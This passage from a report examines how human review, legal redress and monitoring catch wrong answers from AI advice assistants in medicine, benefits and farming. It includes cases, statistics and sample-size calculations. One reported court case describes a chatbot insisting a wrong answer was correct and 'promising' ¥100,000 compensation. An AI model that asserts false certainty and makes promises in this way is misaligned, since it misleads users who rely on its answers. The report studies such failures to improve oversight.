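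The experts ignored about 1 percent of medical questions and 25 percent of logistical ones, such as when to arrive at the hospital, leaving the answers unverified. Patients asked most of the ignored logistical questions the day before surgery, when they repeated them and had the least time to wait. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that staff had little reason to answer questions about one patient's appointment, because those answers couldn't be added to the document collection to reduce their later work. A review system can therefore have a high overall completion rate and still fail the people who need answers soonest.

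The experts sometimes disagreed about what was right. The assistant told one user that patients could wash their hair ten days after surgery. One doctor approved the answer, and another changed it to two weeks. Both versions ended up in the collection, and the assistant then gave "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10-14 days", which individual doctors kept correcting. The value of A here therefore depends on which doctor is on duty.

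In an earlier study with 55 participants, Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) found that users trusted CataractBot because experts verified its answers. That trust is justified only after a doctor has replied.

### Nurse-midwives who see only the gaps

ASHABot costs less to run because staff see fewer questions. Before the field study, test users asked it 374 questions and graded its answers. It gave 273 accurate and complete answers, 17 incomplete ones and 9 inaccurate ones, and said it didn't know the other 75. Only those 75 questions would go to the nurse-midwives, so the 26 flawed answers, about 9 percent of those it gave, would reach the health worker unchecked.

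Many of the 75 questions didn't need a nurse-midwife. According to *ASHABot*, the assistant failed to answer them mainly because of errors in translation and transcription. In one case, the software translated "ASHA", the title of the health workers, as "hope". The team has since made changes to reduce these errors, but the cases show that an assistant's failure to answer is a poor guide to where staff are most needed.

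The system combines several nurse-midwives' replies because they have only 18 months of training and may not know the answer. It sends the health worker the most common reply, and asks more people if it gets fewer than three relevant replies or the vote is tied. If each nurse-midwife is right 70 percent of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 78 percent

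of the time. But if each is right only 40 percent of the time, perhaps because a common misunderstanding leads most of them to the same wrong answer, the majority is right just 35 percent of the time. Voting helps on questions that most of the group can answer and makes things worse on those that most of them get wrong.

Getting three replies to each of the 75 questions would also triple the work, from 75 replies to 225. One person checking every answer would give 374 replies, so the saving would fall from 299 replies to 149.

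### An AI that checks the clinician

At Penda, the clinician examines the patient and writes notes in the electronic record. When she moves on from a section such as the diagnosis or the medicines, software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. A green mark means the model found no problem, and a yellow one offers advice she can choose to open. A red alert appears on the screen, and she has to read and acknowledge it before she continues, but she still makes the decision.

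The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, where some clinicians used AI Consult and others worked without it. Independent doctors reviewed the records and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the AI Consult group. According to the study, the tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35 to 29 percent of visits and treatment errors from 55 to 48 percent. Many errors remained, but this is a real improvement for a tool that runs in the background.

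The benefit to patients is less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many of these patients would probably have recovered anyway. The reviewing doctors judged care from written records, so some of the measured improvement may come from clinicians writing down more of what they did. The doctors' independent ratings are important because several of the researchers work for Penda or OpenAI. GPT-4.1 rated the same care and found a 22 percent reduction in treatment errors, while the doctors found 13 percent.

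The timing of the feedback mattered a great deal. In an earlier version, clinicians had to ask for feedback, and they used it in only about 60 percent of visits. The developers then tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Korom and colleagues also report that Penda chose a fast model over slower reasoning models because clinicians were less likely to use late advice.

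This arrangement probably protects better against over-reliance, since the clinician has formed her own view before she sees the AI's. The caseworkers in California, by contrast, saw the suggestion together with the question. A benefits service could copy Penda by having the adviser write her answer first and then ask the assistant what she had missed. This would make the service slower, and it can't help someone using a consumer chatbot alone, because there is no adviser's answer to check.

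### Reviewing only some of the answers

Few services can review everything, so most have to choose what to check. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the error rate. State and federal teams in the US, for example, check a random sample of unemployment decisions every quarter. But a sample has to be large to rule out rare harm. Penda's staff reviewed 100 random cases from the earlier version of AI Consult and found no harmful advice in the 99 they could score. As with the sesame farmer's run of good answers, this rules out only harm rates above about 3 percent. Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day, so with one response per visit, a 3 percent rate would mean about 30 harmful responses a day.

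Reviewers catch more errors for the same effort when they check the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose an assistant drafts 1,000 answers, 40 of them wrong, and staff can check 200 before they go out. Staff catch 60 percent of the errors in the answers they check. A random 200 will contain about 8 wrong answers, and staff will catch about 5. If software picks out a riskier 200 that contains 24 of the wrong answers, they will catch about 14. The other 16 errors are among the 800 answers that nobody reads, so staff should spend some of their time checking a random sample of those to learn what the software misses.

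A warning system also has to leave most cases unflagged, because clinicians begin to ignore alerts that come too often. In Penda's early tests, gaps in the patient's history triggered too many red alerts, so the team relaxed the threshold. It kept the red alert for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse. Risk can also depend on the stakes, and Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot at all for the most consequential questions, such as whether a client is eligible.

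### Testing the reviewers

A manager can't tell how well a reviewer catches errors from the number of drafts she approves, because a high approval rate could mean good drafts or a careless reviewer. One way to find out is to add drafts that experts know are wrong to her queue and count how many she rejects. The system must stop any of these test drafts that she approves from reaching a client.

The errors used to test reviewers have to resemble real ones. The California experiment included a check that told participants to choose a particular wrong option, and 37 percent missed the instruction. Those who passed the check were not significantly more accurate overall than those who failed. On easy questions with a wrong suggestion, people who passed scored only 23.9 percent, so paying attention did not protect them. A reviewer may notice a strange instruction and still miss a plausible mistake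 about household income. A better test would use a draft that leaves out the pension deduction but is otherwise correct.

A single test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. If she catches 10 of 20 seeded errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 percent. It makes more sense to combine a team's results and see which kinds of error most members miss. The test should also include drafts known to be correct, since otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

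Seeding drafts with errors takes time, and staff may resent it if managers use it to punish them. It could also teach them to look only for the types of error in the test. But when an assistant is wrong 2 percent of the time, someone who reviews 50 drafts a day will get about one with a real error, and she may never find out about those she missed. Seeded errors at least give her some feedback.

### When review only moves the blame

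Some critics argue that a reviewer who can't realistically catch errors is there mainly to take the blame for them. Suppose a supervisor sees a draft telling the carer in the running example that she earns too much, but not the message where she mentioned her pension. The figures in the draft are correct, so the supervisor approves it. B is zero in this case because the supervisor had no realistic way to catch the error, but if the carer complains, the organisation can still point out that a person checked the answer.

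Magesh and colleagues mention the worry that people who trust a model too much become "mere functionaries". The nurse-midwives who answered ASHABot's questions worried about the extra work and their accountability for what they wrote, but they at least wrote the replies themselves. A supervisor who gets a finished draft and half a minute to approve it has less influence over the answer and may carry as much of the blame.

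The argument holds for reviews like that one, but not for all reviews. The adjudicators in Colorado saw the whole claim and improved the drafts, and the doctors in Utah's pilot held back about one in eleven of the renewals the AI recommended. An organisation with a reviewer, even one the law requires, can measure A and B to find out which kind of review it has. If B is close to zero, asking the supervisor to concentrate harder is unlikely to help much. She needs the client's original message, the relevant passages from the rules, enough time to compare them, and permission to send a draft back when she can't tell whether it is right.

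## Liability, redress and monitoring after release

When a wrong answer gets past every check, the person who acted on it bears the loss first. Whether they can recover any of that loss depends on who ran the assistant, what they lost and whether they can prove what the assistant told them.

### Wrong official advice in the United States

American courts settled much of this question for benefits long before chatbots gave advice. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with poor eyesight, received a disability annuity that would stop if he earned too much. In 1986 he was offered overtime as a school bus driver, so he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist said he would lose the annuity only if he went over the limit two years in a row, and gave him an official form that stated the same rule. But in 1982 Congress had changed the test to a single year. Richmond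 went over the limit once and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), seven of the nine US Supreme Court justices ruled against a man who had relied on a federal employee's wrong advice about his benefits. The majority reasoned that under the Constitution the Treasury can pay only what a statute authorises, whatever an official has mistakenly said. The law that lets people sue the federal government for its employees' wrongs didn't help him either, because it excludes misrepresentation. An answer from America.gov presumably can't bind the Treasury, since even a federal employee with an official form can't.

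The majority also argued that if the government had to pay for wrong advice, it would give less advice, and people who can't afford private advice would lose the most. This is a serious argument, but it was about hundreds of thousands of employees whose mistakes nobody could fully prevent. An agency can correct a chatbot in one place. But if the chatbot repeats one error to 10,000 people, the agency could owe all of them money.

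Congress can make exceptions, and in 1989 it made one for Social Security. The Social Security Administration's *Deemed Filing Date Based on Misinformation* gives the example of a widow who asks about benefits at 60 and is wrongly told she must wait until 62. When she learns of the error, the agency can treat her as having applied at 60. Otherwise, it is very hard to put things right after someone is wrongly told they don't qualify.

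The rule applies only if the wrong information came from one of the agency's own employees in reply to a specific question. General pamphlets and information from other agencies don't count as proof. Read literally, the rule excludes answers from America.gov and probably from the agency's own telephone bot, which isn't an employee. Adding a few words would extend it to official software. Claims about a chatbot's answers might even be easier to prove, because the claimant's word alone is not enough and the agency prefers written records, which a chatbot can keep automatically.

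### Benefit debts in Britain

In Britain, whether the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) can recover an overpayment depends on the benefit. Shaw (2026) explains in *Dealing with UC overpayments* that the DWP can recover overpaid Carer's Allowance only if the claimant misrepresented or failed to disclose a material fact. It can always recover overpaid Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, even if the mistake was entirely its own.

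Suppose an assistant wrongly tells the carer in the running example that extra hours at work won't affect her Carer's Allowance, so she doesn't report them. She has failed to disclose a material fact, and the DWP can probably reclaim the overpayment. Having typed her new earnings into GOV.UK Chat is unlikely to help her, because she normally has to tell the office that administers the benefit.

A Universal Credit claimant who has been overpaid can ask the DWP to waive the debt, but it rarely agrees. The Child Poverty Action Group's *Early warning system ebulletin May 2022* (2022) compares 337,000 new overpayments caused by official error in 2020/21 with about 10 successful waiver requests. Most people evidently never asked, and those who did usually failed. The DWP granted 9 of the 96 requests made from February to December 2021, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's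 *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*. The DWP's guidance has since become broader, and staff should now consider what the department told the claimant and whether she made financial commitments because of it.

She can't appeal against the decision to recover the money, but she can challenge the amount and ask the High Court to review a refusal to waive recovery. In a 2023 case the court confirmed that the DWP sometimes can't lawfully recover an overpayment. According to Shaw, a claimant has an arguable case if she explained her situation fully and accurately, the DWP assured her that the award was right and went on overpaying her, and she relied on that to her detriment. A general answer from a chatbot that can't see her award is a weak substitute for such an assurance.

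The DWP currently limits deductions for a single person aged 25 or over to £63.74 a month, so a debt of £2,000 would take 32 months to clear.

In principle, tax law gives people a little more protection. Which? explains that HMRC, the tax authority, may have to honour its own wrong advice if the taxpayer reasonably relied on it and enforcing the law would be so unfair that it would be an abuse of power. But GOV.UK Chat repeatedly tells users to check the linked guidance, so Which? thinks its errors are unlikely to get anyone out of a penalty. A warning may therefore weaken people's claims even if it does little to change how they use an answer.

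### Companies and their chatbots

The Appropriations Clause does not protect companies. The best-known case is Moffatt v. Air Canada, which a Canadian small-claims tribunal decided in 2024. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, in *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, describe how Mr Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a normal ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, which contradicted another page on the same website.

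Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this "remarkable" and awarded the customer C$650.88 for negligent misrepresentation. It held that a customer couldn't be expected to know which part of the website was accurate. *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that a German appeal court in Hamm also rejected a medical practice's defence that its website chatbot, which had misled consumers, was a third party.

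These rulings should help customers of a pharmacy or seed merchant whose assistant misdescribes the firm's goods. They help less when a general chatbot gets the rules on Carer's Allowance wrong, because the company behind it didn't write those rules and may never have charged the user.

A Chinese case is closer to that situation. A chatbot gave a user a wrong answer, insisted it was right, "promised" to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong and invited the user to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued and lost, and the judgment is final, according to Gowling WLG. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the court treated the answer as a service, not a product, so the user had to show both fault and harm. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) reports that the company had met its duty of care,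 in part by using common industry measures to improve accuracy and by warning users about errors.

The sesame farmer in Chuzhou could easily show harm, but proving fault would be harder. His app also carried a warning, although he never noticed it. He might persuade a court to expect more of an app that recommends herbicides than of a general chatbot.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, reports that a Munich court held Google directly liable in May 2026 after its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, wrongly described a publisher as running subscription scams. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives the court's reasons: the summaries use their own words, they included claims found in no source, and treating them as ordinary search results would leave the victims without a remedy. The court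 rejected Google's argument that users should check the results themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

The injunction is temporary, and *Google to challenge German ruling* (Foo, 2026) reports that Google will appeal. The ruling also concerned a false statement about the publisher, so it doesn't establish that a reader who took the wrong dose because of an AI summary could claim compensation.

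### Informing and deciding

Governments regulate decisions about benefits more strictly than information about them. In the United States, public employees must do some of this work. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) traces the rule to 1939, when Congress responded to late payments and political appointments by requiring states to hire on merit for programmes such as unemployment insurance. To decide which tasks these "merit staff" must do, the Labor Department refers states to a federal test for "inherently governmental" work. Such work includes decisions that require substantial discretion and significantly affect someone's life, liberty or property.

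By convention, contractors and machines may give general guidance, but only civil servants may advise on a particular claim. Ho and colleagues point out that chatbots blur this distinction. "You must report a new job" is general guidance, while "You don't need to report yours" is advice on a claim, even if an official makes the formal decision later. A state assistant meant only to give information can therefore advise on a claim in a single sentence, depending on what the user asks.

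The staffing rules bind state agencies but not the companies that run consumer chatbots. If a state complies by making its own assistant refuse every personal question, claimants can ask ChatGPT those questions instead.

The EU's AI Act draws a similar line. It classes systems as high-risk if public authorities, or others acting for them, use them to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight now start in December 2027. An assistant that only explains the rules doesn't evaluate anyone, so it probably falls outside this category. If a ministry's assistant takes a woman's income and household and replies that she doesn't qualify, that reply is much harder to describe as mere information, though the Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks. A consumer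 chatbot that gives her the same reply falls outside the category because no public authority is using it.

Strict rules for decisions make sense. Ho and colleagues cite Michigan's automated fraud detection system, which accused nearly 40,000 people of fraud and had an error rate of 93 percent. But someone whom an assistant wrongly discourages from claiming benefits never gets a decision they can appeal.

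Part of Ho and colleagues' proposal is to make agencies measure how often their systems are wrong and compare that with the error rate of human staff. The human standard isn't always high. In 2023, nearly half of the denials of US food assistance were improper or came without adequate notice.

### Medicines and pesticides

In the US, the UK and the EU, whether medication software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. It can count if it is meant to help diagnose or treat individual patients, but general reference information usually falls outside. A warning that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin is the kind of general information found in a leaflet, while an assistant that reads a patient's kidney results and sets her dose is much more like a device. US law exempts some decision-support software, but only if it serves health professionals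 who can review the reasons for its recommendations, so the exemption doesn't cover a patient using a chatbot alone.

A statement such as OpenAI's, that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", matters more to the company than to the user because it supports the argument that the product isn't a medical device. Regulators can also consider how a company designs and advertises its software, so the statement doesn't settle the question. Doctronic, whose system in Utah renews prescriptions, needed a special agreement with the state.

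Pesticide law puts much of the responsibility on the farmer. In the US, it is illegal to use a registered pesticide in a way that conflicts with its label, no matter who recommended that use. California also requires a licence for people who recommend pesticides for agricultural use, and EU law requires member states to set up training and certification for professional advisers. Legislators wrote these rules for human advisers, and it is unclear how they apply to an app. An extension officer who passes on an assistant's recommendation is easier to hold responsible, because she is the one giving the advice.

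### Testing the same questions again

Redress comes late and often fails, so an operator needs to find errors while people can still avoid the loss. Monitoring starts with a log, which should record each question and answer, the date, the passages the system fetched, and the versions of the model and the document index. Without these details, the operator can't tell whether an error came from an old page or a new model.

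The team also needs a set of test questions with expert-approved answers, and should run them after every change to a rule, a document or the model. If a benefit limit rises in April, the set should include one question about March and another about May.

The questions also need to be run between known changes. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods on the more sensitive civic questions. But some answers presented outdated policies or figures as current, several gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

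Suppose an assistant gives the wrong earnings limit on one day in seven, at random. A single test has an 86 percent chance of missing the problem. The chance that daily tests find it within a week is

1 − (6/7)^7 ≈ 66 percent

and within two weeks it is 88 percent. A carer asks only once, so a pass on Monday is no help to her if she asked on Sunday.

### How many answers to check

Test questions cover only what the team thought of, so experts should also grade a random sample of real answers. If a share r of all answers contains a serious error, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is

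(1 − r)^n

To rule out a rate of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, n has to be large enough to bring this chance down to 5 percent:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The team therefore needs 299 answers with no serious errors. If it expects one error, it should plan for 473 answers, or 628 if it expects two. It has to choose the sample size beforehand, because a team that keeps adding answers until it passes will pass too often.

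The number of answers a team must check hardly depends on how many people use the service, but the number of people harmed can. A serious error rate just under 1 percent would have meant nearly 150 serious errors among the 15,000 questions that GOV.UK Chat received in its first seven weeks. For medicines, a team might want to rule out a rate of one in 1,000, which takes 2,995 checked answers without a serious error. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 500 hours of expert time, compared with 50 hours for the 299 answers needed to rule out a rate of 1 percent.

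A clean sample can be misleading because graders miss errors. If they catch only 80 percent of the serious ones, the team needs 373 clean answers instead of 299. A low overall error rate can also hide a high rate in one subject. Suppose 5 percent of questions involve pension contributions, and the assistant gets a tenth of those seriously wrong but makes no serious errors elsewhere. The overall rate is only 0.5 percent, and a sample of 299 answers has a 22 percent chance of containing no serious errors. The team would have to sample pension questions separately.

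User reports can help identify where to look for errors. GOV.UK Chat, for example, has a feedback option in its menu. But people report only the errors they notice, so a low number of reports is weak evidence of a low error rate.

### When to switch it off

Before release, the team should write down the conditions for switching the assistant off, because people who have spent two years on an assistant will find reasons to keep it running. The table shows how three possible rules would work with a random sample of 300 answers a month, assuming that graders catch every serious error.

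| Pause if the sample contains at least | Chance of a pause if the true rate is 0.2% | If it is 1% | If it is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 serious error | 45% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 4 serious errors | Under 1% | 35% | 98% |
| 7 serious errors | Almost 0% | 3% | 80% |

The strictest rule would pause a fairly good service almost every other month, while the loosest would let a service with a 3 percent error rate continue one month in five. Four errors may be a sensible limit for benefits advice, where some losses can be recovered. For medication advice, one confirmed answer that could have killed someone should be enough to pause the service without waiting for the end of the month.

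Switching off the assistant also has drawbacks, because some users will go to a general chatbot instead. Pausing one subject is usually better than pausing the whole service. If the assistant is wrong about pension deductions, it can pass those questions to an adviser and keep answering questions about how to apply.

### Correction notices

Fixing the assistant doesn't help people who have already received a wrong answer. If each log entry lists the source passages behind the answer, the team can find every conversation that used a faulty passage and send a correction. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* argues that, depending on the circumstances, an organisation may have to investigate a wrong answer, find out whether other users were affected and remedy the harm.

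A conversation containing wrong advice is easier to find than the person who received it. Which? reports that GOV.UK Chat keeps a user's history for 90 days and its own logs for 12 months, separately from the identities people use to sign in. This separation protects privacy but makes users harder to trace. The app could show a correction beside the saved conversation without an official having to look up the user's name. This would no longer work after 90 days, although the government would still have the log. It also would not reach a neighbour with whom a farmer had shared the advice.

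How soon users must be told about wrong advice depends on what they could lose. If a carer learns within three months that the assistant was wrong about her pension, she can have her claim backdated and lose nothing. Someone advised to take the wrong dose may need to be told within hours, and a farmer given wrong advice about a herbicide may need to be told before filling the sprayer.

A useful correction notice quotes the wrong answer, gives the right one and tells the person what to do and by when. It also gives them written proof that they were misinformed, which they may need for a waiver request or a court case. That proof gives organisations a reason not to send notices, so regulators and public bodies that buy assistants should probably make the notices compulsory.
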